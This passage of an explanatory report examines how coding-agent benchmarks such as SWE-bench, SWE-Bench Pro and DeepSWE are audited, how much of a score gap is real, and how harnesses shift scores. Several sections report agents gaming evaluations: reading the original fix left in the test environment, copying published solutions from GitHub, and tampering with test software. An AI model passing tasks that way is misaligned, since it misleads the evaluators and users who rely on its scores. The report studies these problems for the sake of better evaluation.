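Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written patches, all of which the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, and METR used that figure as its baseline. A model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches, because 34 is half of 68.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 points below the automated ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were wordy or didn't follow the project's standards, problems that a second draft could easily fix. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem. GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Claude models on code quality, a difference that pass rates don't show.

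METR was cautious about what it concluded from this. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets to revise. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run. The models are now several generations old, so the gap may be smaller today. But the study undermines the natural assumption that an agent scoring 60% can handle 60% of a project's bug reports.

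One of METR's smaller results is hard to reconcile with the complaints that the tests are too strict. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This may be partly because a maintainer's approval is harder to get than a pass on loosened tests. METR also did not choose these patches at random, and 27 tasks from three projects are too few to set against a review of all 500. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that somebody would have wanted every patch that failed the original tests but passed looser ones.

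### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be a harder, cleaner successor to SWE-bench. Its 731 public tasks come from 11 projects in several programming languages and require larger repairs. But Scale AI, which built it and also sells evaluation services to AI companies, took the tasks from the projects' recorded changes, much as SWE-bench had. The tests therefore had the same weakness. The people who wrote them wanted to confirm one particular repair and had no reason to allow for others.

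In May 2026, Datacurve, a startup that sells training data, published an audit of Pro and a benchmark of its own. It drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. An AI judge then independently decided whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared the judge's verdicts with the grader's.

VentureBeat reported that Pro's graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time, rejected correct ones 24% of the time, and made mistakes in 32% of verdicts overall. These figures fit together only if the first two are shares of all attempts, in which case the graders accepted about 76 wrong patches and rejected about 216 correct ones out of 900. If they were shares of the wrong and correct solutions respectively, the overall error rate would have to fall between 8.5% and 24%.

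The distinction makes the audit's findings about the graders worse. If half of the 900 patches were correct, for example, the graders would have rejected 48% of the correct ones, twice the rate that the usual wording suggests.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. One badly written test could account for up to 30 of the mistaken verdicts, because every configuration attempted the same 30 tasks. The judge was an AI system and could also be wrong. A write-up of *DeepSWE*, a conference talk by a Datacurve engineer (Shi, 2026), notes that the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between grader and judge, which is more accurate than calling it an error rate. Datacurve's website is less careful, describing Pro's tasks as single-file changes although VentureBeat's report of the launch put the average at five files.

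The audit also found that about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes on Pro, and 25% of Opus 4.6's, came from reading the original fix, which was still in the test environment. The GPT models never did this. Such passes inflate scores, as contamination does, but they are easier to prevent because testers can remove the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes removing it from its own copy of the benchmark and warns that official copies may still have the problem. Pro scores for the same model may therefore not be comparable if they come from different copies.

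### OpenAI withdraws its advice

In July, OpenAI also audited Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, identifying 200 tasks as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken.

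OpenAI's percentages, 27.4% and 34.1%, are shares of all 731 tasks. The engineers looked only at the 286 tasks the filter flagged, and judged 87% of them to be broken. Neither review covered the other 445, and any flaws the filter missed would push the true share above 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of Pro about five months after making it.

Models can pass broken tasks, which is how the best score on Pro could climb from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months even though an estimated 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tasks have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the problem the engineers chose most often, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%. On tasks with tests that are too strict, a model can succeed with a lucky guess or a leaked answer. A high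 score on Pro may therefore include a fair number of passes that a model didn't earn.

### Does self-interest explain the findings?

Within half a year, OpenAI, which sells coding models, told the industry to abandon two benchmarks. METR mentions that Anthropic's models had held the best scores on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, for most of the benchmark's history. It is reasonable to wonder whether OpenAI criticizes benchmarks because its rival does well on them.

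The best evidence against this comes from Scale AI, which had good reason to defend its own benchmark. It reviewed all 731 tasks with another AI company, Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 228 of the repairs dealt mainly with the grading software or the test environment, and some were minor. But another 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions never stated. In one, the agent had to report the name of a Mac application. The instructions led agents to answer "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample".

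Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours repairing the flagged tasks. Whenever they rewrote an instruction in response to a flag, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone.

Aggarwal and Hu, who work at a university, used one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI as judges and found overly strict tests in 35% of Pro's tasks. So a startup, an AI company, two academics and the benchmark's own maker all found widespread faults. Their work is not wholly independent, because most of them used AI models to find the flaws, and Aggarwal and Hu checked their judges partly against labels from OpenAI's earlier screening. Dan and colleagues' last round of audits and OpenAI's AI-assisted review each flagged exactly 200 tasks, though not necessarily the same ones. The agreement is still strong enough to settle that the faults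 are real, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

Repairing the benchmark did not bring OpenAI's models level with Anthropic's. On the 642 tasks in the new version, with outside sources of answers blocked, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5%. The comparison is not quite equal, because Opus 5 ran at a higher effort setting than Astra. Both companies' best models had also changed since OpenAI's audit, but the results show that Pro's faulty grading was not hiding a lead for OpenAI.

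None of this explains why OpenAI chose to audit these benchmarks or why it did so when it did. A company can look harder for faults in benchmarks where it is losing, even if the faults it finds are real. In OpenAI's favour, it had created SWE-bench Verified, and its contamination report began with its own model. It is fair to suspect OpenAI's priorities, but that suspicion is a poor reason to reject the audits.

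The repaired scores make the leading models harder to rank. Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks, and each task was solved by at least one system. Many of the failures that used to separate frontier models on Pro were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. Dan and colleagues also selected a Hard set of 51 tasks, which does separate the leaders from cheaper models: Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30 of them and Astra 46. But they concede that even this set does not separate the top four systems.

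Blocking network access does not prevent memorisation either, since the projects and their repairs were public before the companies trained these models. Copying during the test had also been a serious problem. Before Scale AI closed off the network, one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the original passes had depended on copying.

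### DeepSWE, the proposed repair

Datacurve built its own benchmark, DeepSWE, on the view that repairing old tasks is not enough. Experienced open-source developers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, often for projects they help to maintain. The tasks cover 91 projects and five programming languages. The projects never adopted the solutions, so models had no published fix to learn or look up. The developers also wrote new tests that check what the code does, regardless of how it does it.

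DeepSWE's average reference solution adds 668 lines of code, against 120 for Pro, but its average prompt is less than half as long. Datacurve also left out Pro's instruction not to modify the tests. That instruction had apparently discouraged agents from writing and running their own tests, which most employers would want them to do. GPT-5.4 wrote and ran its own tests in more than 80% of its DeepSWE attempts but only 18% of its Pro attempts. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were over 80% and 28%.

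According to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, each configuration attempts the full set four times, and running out of time counts as a failure. In the first ranking, in May, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. The models were also much further apart than on Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had scored 39% on Pro but scored zero on DeepSWE.

Within days, a programmer had found problems with DeepSWE. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions through its own tests, which took less than an hour and cost under a dollar. All 113 failed. Kim found that his setup was missing a piece of software, fixed it and ran everything again. This time four solutions failed, and they failed again when he ran each one alone. He could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or some outside software had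 changed. Four bad tasks out of 113 would be a far better record than Pro's, but it is strange that a company selling reliable grading had apparently not run such a cheap check.

Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) followed in June. Datacurve kept the same tasks but fixed problems with outside software and removed unreliable tests from some of them. Grading now runs in a clean environment, separate from the agent's, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the test software. The results also list each test by name, so readers can see if one was skipped. The table gives each model's score in its best configuration on version 1.1, and its earlier score if it had one.

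| Model and effort setting | Version 1 | Version 1.1 (14 June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | – | 70% ± 4 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 70% | 67% ± 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 58% | 59% ± 2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 56% | 52% ± 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 28% | 37% ± 2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | – | 31% ± 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 32% | 30% ± 4 |

Datacurve did not announce withdrawing any scores, and it kept the old results on display beside the new ones. It also searched the 91 projects for code resembling its solutions, found none as of 5 June, and concluded that in version 1 no agent could have copied an answer from a project's history. Most scores moved by only a few points, and the order at the top stayed the same among models tested on both versions. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash gained nine points even though the model itself had not changed.

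Claude Fable 5 took the lead, scoring three points higher than GPT-5.5 at about three times the cost per task. The margins of error overlap, so this was close to a tie. Fable's score also leaves out some attempts because a US government directive suspended access to the model partway through. Across all effort settings, 73 of its 2,260 attempts never finished. Fable 5 still led on 1 July, according to Shi, who also noted that Artificial Analysis had replaced the Pro tasks in its coding index with DeepSWE.

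Datacurve's claim to better tests has some outside support. For a separate project, *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used an AI model to score the quality of each task's tests from 0 to 100 and kept the tasks that scored at least 80, which were 110 of DeepSWE's 113 but only 461 of Pro's 731. These scores come from another AI judge, but Datacurve did not help choose the threshold.

DeepSWE also has weaknesses. Its tasks involve little debugging or tidying of existing code, and none are in Java or C++. Its protection against contamination will also wear off, because Datacurve published the tasks with their reference solutions, as its documentation confirms. Any model trained since May could have seen both.

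The wide spread of scores on DeepSWE has already disappeared among the top models. Four of the six models in OpenAI's September launch table scored within 1.4 points of one another, a difference of less than two tasks out of 113.

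## When a gap in scores is a real difference

In OpenAI's September launch table, GPT-6 Astra scores 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8%. The benchmark has 113 tasks, so Astra's lead amounts to about a third of one task. Fractions are possible because systems normally attempt each task four times. OpenAI gives no margin of error for either score. A lead this small is not evidence that Astra is the better coding model, though it may well be.

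### How much depends on the choice of tasks

DeepSWE's tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks a developer might give a model. If Datacurve had commissioned a different 113 tasks of the same kind, each model's score would have been different, because a few more or a few fewer of the tasks would have suited it. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the standard error by multiplying the pass rate by the failure rate, dividing by the number of tasks and taking the square root. For a pass rate of 74% on 113 tasks, the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 113) ≈ 0.041, or about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so a score of 74% is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 66% to 82%.

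The gap between two models' scores has a larger error than either score, because chance affects both. Here the error is 5.8 points, so a lead would have to exceed 11 points to pass the usual threshold, which equally good models would cross by chance only 5% of the time. This calculation is somewhat too strict, because it assumes one attempt per task and treats the two models as if they had been tested on different tasks. But no reasonable correction would bring a lead of 0.3 points past the threshold.

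Miller's formula assumes that a benchmark's tasks come from an imaginary, infinite pool of similar questions. That assumption is hard to avoid when judging a claim to be the best model for software engineering, because the claim is about work outside the benchmark, even though Datacurve did not draw its tasks at random. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, accepts that without such a pool, the gap on these exact tasks is a fact and needs no statistical test. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a case where that is the right way to think, a driving-theory exam whose published questions are the only ones that matter.

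The formula can also understate the error. A model that solves one task from a project is more likely to solve others from it, so ten tasks from the same project provide less evidence than ten from separate projects. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. This is a bigger worry for SWE-bench Verified, which takes 500 tasks from 12 projects, than for DeepSWE, which takes 113 tasks from 91 projects.

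### What repeated attempts can fix

A model can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models through SWE-bench Verified ten times for each combination of two harnesses and two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Devstral 2, for example, averaged 63.5% in the simpler harness, with runs from 61.8% to 65.0%.

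Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still differ from run to run. In one pair of runs on a Django task, the first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical. Then one run planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

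These models are well below the frontier, and stronger ones may be steadier. But newer systems still vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of GLM-5.1 with the same setup on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100, presumably because lucky and unlucky results mostly cancelled out.

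There is no such cancelling when someone tries two agents on a single task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) analysed 584 runs in which agents improved a program that predicts flight delays. Results typically varied more between runs of the same agent and model than between the averages of different pairings. When two agents were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. A larger model's average result was seven standard errors better than a smaller one's, which leaves almost no doubt that the difference was real, but comparing one run of each still favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

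Single attempts are a weak guide on most DeepSWE tasks too. Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, resampled the benchmark's published attempts, which covered 50 combinations of model and effort setting. One attempt per combination dependably tracked the full scores on only 22 of the 113 tasks, even by the fairly modest standard of a 0.5 correlation.

Running a benchmark several times and averaging the results makes it easier to tell whether a small gap is real. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. One run is usually enough to detect a 10-point difference.

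But repeated attempts can reduce the standard error only so far, because they don't add new tasks. Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In that case, four attempts at each task would cut a standard error of 4.1 points by about 30%, to 2.9, and no number of attempts could cut it by more than about 42%, to 2.4. Wang describes an extreme case in which one model always gets the same 50 questions out of 100 right and another always gets the same 52. Running the models again wouldn't change their scores, but the two-question lead could still easily come from the choice of questions.

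Some published margins therefore cover less than they seem to. Epoch AI notes that the interval on DeepSWE's leaderboard reflects only variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59%, give or take 2 points, and those 2 points indicate how far the score would move if someone ran the same 113 tasks again. If they are the usual 95% interval, including the choice of tasks would widen it to roughly 8 points either way. Wang makes the same complaint about the intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark built on 32 web applications, is more careful. It reports the variation over three runs, treats a tiny gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as noise, and warns that its margins leave out the choice of applications.

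### Comparing two models task by task

A better analysis is a paired comparison, which compares the two models' results on each task. Because both models attempted the same tasks, neither could have scored higher just by getting easier questions. Across 40 pairs of language models on general tests, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half.

The standard method for pass-or-fail results is the McNemar test. It counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed, since the rest favour neither model. If the models are equally good, which of them solved each of these tasks is like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided as the real one. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a value below 5% counts as a significant difference.

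Suppose model A solves six more tasks than model B. If A alone solved six and B alone solved none, the p-value is 3%, and the lead is significant. If A alone solved ten and B alone solved four, the lead is still six tasks, but the p-value is 18%. The totals would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from a launch table.

When each model has one attempt per task, a lead of five tasks or fewer cannot pass this test at the 5% level, because even a split of five to nil has a p-value of 6%. The smallest lead that can pass is six tasks, which is 5.3 points on DeepSWE and 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. Most leads need to be larger, because each model usually solves some tasks that the other fails.

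A small gap can still be significant when both models fail few tasks. On the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 failed four of 642 tasks and GPT-6 Astra failed about 20, a gap of 2.5 points. Even in the case least favourable to Opus, where the two failed entirely different tasks, Opus alone would have solved about 20 tasks and Astra alone four, giving a p-value of about 0.2%. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but Opus ran at a higher effort setting, which may explain some or all of the gap. On the benchmark's 51-task Hard set, Astra failed only five tasks, so no rival could have led it by the six needed for significance.

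Outsiders need task-by-task results to do any of this, but launch tables contain only totals. Shi provides the necessary detail for DeepSWE, listing 36,289 individual results from 68 systems. The McNemar test doesn't directly fit results with several attempts per task, but other paired methods do. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which tests an addition to coding agents, averages three runs per task for the agent with and without the addition. It then repeatedly redraws the 98 tasks at random to see how far the average difference moves. It keeps each task's three runs together, because treating all 294 runs as independent would overstate the evidence. Four of the six comparisons were compatible with no difference.

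### The audit of 254 SWE-bench submissions

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of this kind on a coding leaderboard. SWE-bench's maintainers publish every submission's result on every task, and each submission is a model and harness entered by a team. The researchers downloaded these results on 30 July 2026 and analysed 254 submissions, without running any models themselves. Of these, 134 were to SWE-bench Verified, 84 to a smaller set called Lite, 24 to the full Test split of 2,294 tasks and 12 to a set involving images.

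Two submissions tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified, each solving 396 of 500 tasks, or 79.2%. They solved 378 of the same tasks, and each solved 18 that the other failed. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51. Any differences among their scores came from the remaining 164 tasks, about a third of the benchmark.

Some of this overlap is inevitable among high scorers. If the leading submissions had solved tasks at random, the stronger of two would still have solved about 77% of the tasks the weaker one solved. The actual figure was typically 93.5%. The leading agents were evidently good at the same things, so a customer would have gained little by switching between them for different kinds of bugs.

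Liu and colleagues then ran the exact McNemar test on each neighbouring pair in the top thirty and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The lowest p-value was 54.5%, far above the 5% threshold. Neighbours' totals typically differed by one task, but there were typically 61 tasks that one submission solved and the other didn't. They also found no significant difference between submissions up to five places apart.

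The same McNemar test worked much better on the larger Test split, where it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. This is partly because the split has more tasks and partly because its 24 submissions were more spread out. Their scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so neighbours were typically 42 tasks apart, while the whole top thirty on Verified fitted within 8.8 points. The test's failure on Verified therefore doesn't mean it is too weak to find real differences.

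Dropping the tasks that every model solves can widen the gaps between the leaders' scores without adding evidence that the gaps are real. Liu and colleagues tried this by ranking the models on the 209 tasks that divided the top twenty. The spread of the top thirty more than doubled, to 18.7 points, and three neighbouring pairs changed places. The number of significant differences stayed at zero, because the McNemar test already excluded the tasks on which a pair agreed.

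Adding more tasks of the same kind would help, but very slowly. The researchers estimate that a typical comparison between the closest pairs of top models, excluding exact ties, would need about 26,000 tasks to show a real difference. About 900 could be enough if the leaders got different results on the new tasks and one of them usually won. Benchmark builders would do better to look for such tasks than to aim for a large total.

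Some of the 51 unsolved tasks may be impossible to pass fairly, but Liu and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason the agents failed them. Before these agents existed, human annotators estimated that a third of the 51 would take a programmer more than an hour. They rated only 14% as quick fixes, compared with 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved. This is decent evidence that the unsolved tasks are harder on average. But a hard task can also have an unfair test, and OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in most of the tasks that its o3 model kept failing. Whether these tasks are hard or unfair, they can't help rank the leading agents, because every agent fails them.

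The audit is a limited guide to today's models because its submissions date from 2023 to 2025 and include none of the models released in 2026. Each submission also ran only once, so the tests can't show whether an agent scored higher because it was better or by chance. Accounting for variation between runs would make the rankings even less certain.

A follow-up from November, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), extends the result to other leaderboards. It found no significant difference between any two of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.0. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, two leaders were distinguishable from the rest of the top ten. The spread of the top ten on SWE-bench Verified had shrunk from 19.2 points in September 2024 to 3.6. The earlier audit found a similar spread, so that leaderboard had probably changed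 little since July, and the Terminal-Bench result is the more useful addition.

### Tiers, and what a tie means

If the order within the top thirty means so little, a leaderboard could instead group submissions into performance tiers, as Liu and colleagues propose. They start with the highest-scoring submission and work down the list, adding each submission to the current tier unless it differs significantly from that tier's leader on the McNemar test. A submission that does differ significantly becomes the leader of a new tier.

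| Tier | Submissions | Highest pass rate | Lowest pass rate | Tasks solved, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 8 | 79.2% | 76.4% | 382 to 396 |
| Tier 2 | 12 | 75.6% | 72.4% | 362 to 378 |
| Tier 3 | 10 | 71.8% | 70.4% | 352 to 359 |

The boundaries between tiers are partly a matter of convention. The weakest submission in tier 1 solved only four more tasks than the strongest in tier 2, and a lead of four tasks can't be significant. They are in different tiers only because of how each compares with the leader.

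The number of tiers also depends on how strict the test is. The top thirty contain 435 pairs, and at a 5% threshold about 22 of them would look different by chance even if all thirty agents were equally good. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. It reduced the number of significant pairs from 194 to 41 and left two tiers, of 19 and 11 submissions.

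*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) avoids boundaries between tiers by giving each model a range of possible ranks, based on how many rivals are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. In a field of thirty, a model that no rival significantly beats, and that significantly beats 22 others, would rank somewhere from first to eighth. These ranges are less tidy than a list of tiers, but they are probably a more honest way to present closely matched models.

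Neither method shows that the models in a group are equal, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading their tiers that way. A test can fail to find a difference because there is none, or because there is too little data. To show that two models are practically equal, a tester would have to choose a difference too small to matter, perhaps 3 points, and then show that the true gap is very likely smaller. DeepSWE's totals don't show this for Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because by the simple calculation above, the true gap could be 11 points in either direction.

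A tie can also result from poor measurement. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark of trade-data tasks on which Claude and Kimi tied at 97.5 points and a simple script with no AI in it scored 96.8. The harness did the difficult parts of the job, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates, and the grader checked the form of the answers but not whether they were correct. After the researchers fixed both problems, eight models that had looked alike ranged from 0.974 to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. These were not coding tasks, but a coding benchmark could hide differences between models in the same way if its harness did much of the work or its grader was lenient.

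### Gaps too large for luck

Many gaps between coding models are so large that these cautions matter little. In the first DeepSWE ranking, from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32%, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. That gap is 38 points, and its standard error would be about 6 points even if the two models had attempted different tasks.

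GPT-5.5 led the runner-up, GPT-5.4, by 14 points, a little over two standard errors. That passes the usual threshold even without a paired analysis, and the gap was 15 points in version 1.1 of the benchmark, so the ranking was good evidence for first place. But GPT-5.4 led third-placed Claude Opus 4.7 by only 2 points, about a third of a standard error, which is almost no evidence for the order of second and third.

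In OpenAI's September table, Astra's lead of 2.1 points over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 could easily be luck. Its lead over OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.6 points, which would be about three standard errors even if the benchmark had only 100 tasks. Astra led Gemini 3.8 Flash, which nearly tied with it on DeepSWE, by 38.8 points, or about six standard errors on the same assumption.

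## How harness, effort and safeguards change a score

Even when one model's lead is too large to be due to chance, it may come from something other than the model. The two models may have run in different harnesses, at different effort settings or on different computers, or a safeguard may have stopped one from attempting some tasks. Researchers can measure each effect by keeping the model the same and changing only one of these conditions at a time.

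### One model in several harnesses

Harnesses vary widely in size and design. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line, while Claude Code gives it 43 tools. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) identifies seven methods of shortening a long conversation among 13 open-source harnesses.

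In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested how much the harness matters by running two Chinese models in three open-source harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Each combination attempted the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks from Alibaba, with 15 minutes per task. The instructions were nearly identical in all three harnesses.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus, pass rate | MiniMax M2.5, pass rate | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
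|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 and 1,547,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |

The largest gap in pass rate for one model is 8 points, or four tasks, which is too few to be statistically significant on a paired test. Token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved. The study does not give costs in dollars.

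That ratio is hard to believe. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 13,500 tokens an attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns, which is far too few because harnesses normally resend the whole conversation every turn. Goose probably reports only part of what it uses. Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose gives a total without a breakdown, but consider the ratio sound. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands is safer because both report tokens the same way. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax, but the margins of error overlap.

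The harnesses also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose mostly stopped when it got stuck. OpenHands was the only one that submitted plausible but wrong answers, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A developer who has to check the results might care more about how a harness fails than about four tasks in 50.

Vats and Golev ran each combination once, so they couldn't separate the effect of a harness from the ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured that variation by also rerunning combinations with nothing changed. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning with nothing changed. Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude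 Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. For this model and these tasks, Claude Code's 42 additional tools made no visible difference.

Some pairings of model and harness did matter, and a harness's effect on one model didn't always hold for another. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Many of its responses hit the limit on output length, and OpenCode doesn't let the model continue when that happens. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best in OpenCode, solving 27 of the hard tasks in each of its two runs, compared with 20 and 21 in mini-SWE-agent.

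### When the harness reverses the ranking

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses that accept any model. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. The table shows how many of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks the two leading models solved at high effort.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
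| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 |
| The maker's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

Claude leads by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails by 30.2 points in Pi. Each figure comes from one scored run, so both are uncertain. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, which could be luck, but its deficit in Pi is hard to explain that way. Even if the two models had solved entirely different tasks, the assumption least favourable to GPT, the p-value would be about 2%. The same calculation for Claude's drop from 36 tasks in OpenHands to 19 in Pi gives about 3%. The harness clearly changed the gap between the models, but the evidence that Claude is ahead in any harness is weak.

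Li and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why. Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting. This happened in 34 of the Pi runs on Terminal-Bench and a second benchmark. GPT-6 Astra usually avoided the problem by setting its own time limits. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request with a missing part. In one of those 48, Kimi had finished its design but had not yet written any code.

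These effects are much larger than the ones Liu and Han found. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. A Terminal-Bench task can run for hours, and one stuck command can waste the whole run. SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of shorter repairs. Opus 5.5 solves more than 90% of the easier ones in any of the three harnesses, which leaves little room for a harness to change the result.

A poor adapter between a harness and a benchmark can also make the harness itself look poor. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

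### A common harness or the maker's own

Testers disagree about which harness is fair. Some run every model in the same one, as the Center for AI Safety does on SWE-Bench Pro "to ensure a fair comparison". Because only the model changes, it alone can explain a difference in scores. A shared harness also suits companies that build their own products on a model and will never use the seller's harness.

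Others object that a common harness can still suit some models better than others. AI companies train their models to use particular tools, and a common harness may leave those tools out. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on records from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower when they moved to another. The tools in one company's harness may also be useless to another company's model. *kw-bench* (2026), a test of office work, describes two such mismatches. Codex offered another company's model search and editing tools that it could not call, and Claude Code turned PDF files into page images on the assumption that the model could read images as Claude can.

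Using each maker's own harness avoids this and measures the product customers buy, but it mixes the effects of the model and the harness. If Codex with GPT beats Claude Code with Claude, the reason may be a better model or better software. The choice of harness can shift a score enough to change a headline result. According to msukhareva on the blog AI Realist, the Chinese company Moonshot reported 88.3 for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its own Kimi Code harness, but Artificial Analysis got 85.0 in a different one. The harness is also the most likely reason OpenAI and Anthropic published conflicting scores on that benchmark in June.

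The results in *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) seem to strongly favour the makers' own harnesses. In this benchmark, an agent gets the source code of a real program and must find an input that makes the program run a particular, hard-to-reach piece of code, a skill useful for finding security flaws. Kimi-K2.6 passed 16.7% of the tasks in its maker's harness, Kimi Code, but only 3.7% in Terminus 2, a neutral harness. Qwen3.7-Max passed 13.3% in its maker's harness and none in Terminus 2. Shi and colleagues warn that two models are too few to generalise from.

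Their other results give a second reason for caution, which is that even a neutral harness can lower every model's score. Both models did better still in Claude Code, a rival company's harness, where Kimi passed 35.0% of tasks and Qwen 30.0%. All five models that ran in both Claude Code and the neutral Terminus 2 did worse in Terminus 2. The simplest explanation is that Terminus 2 was a bad fit for these tasks. Kimi was not less active there, since it typically made more than three times as many tool requests as in Kimi Code.

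Other comparisons are split. Several favour the maker's harness:

- On 77 everyday digital tasks in *EverydayBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% in Codex and between 13% and 22% in three other harnesses.
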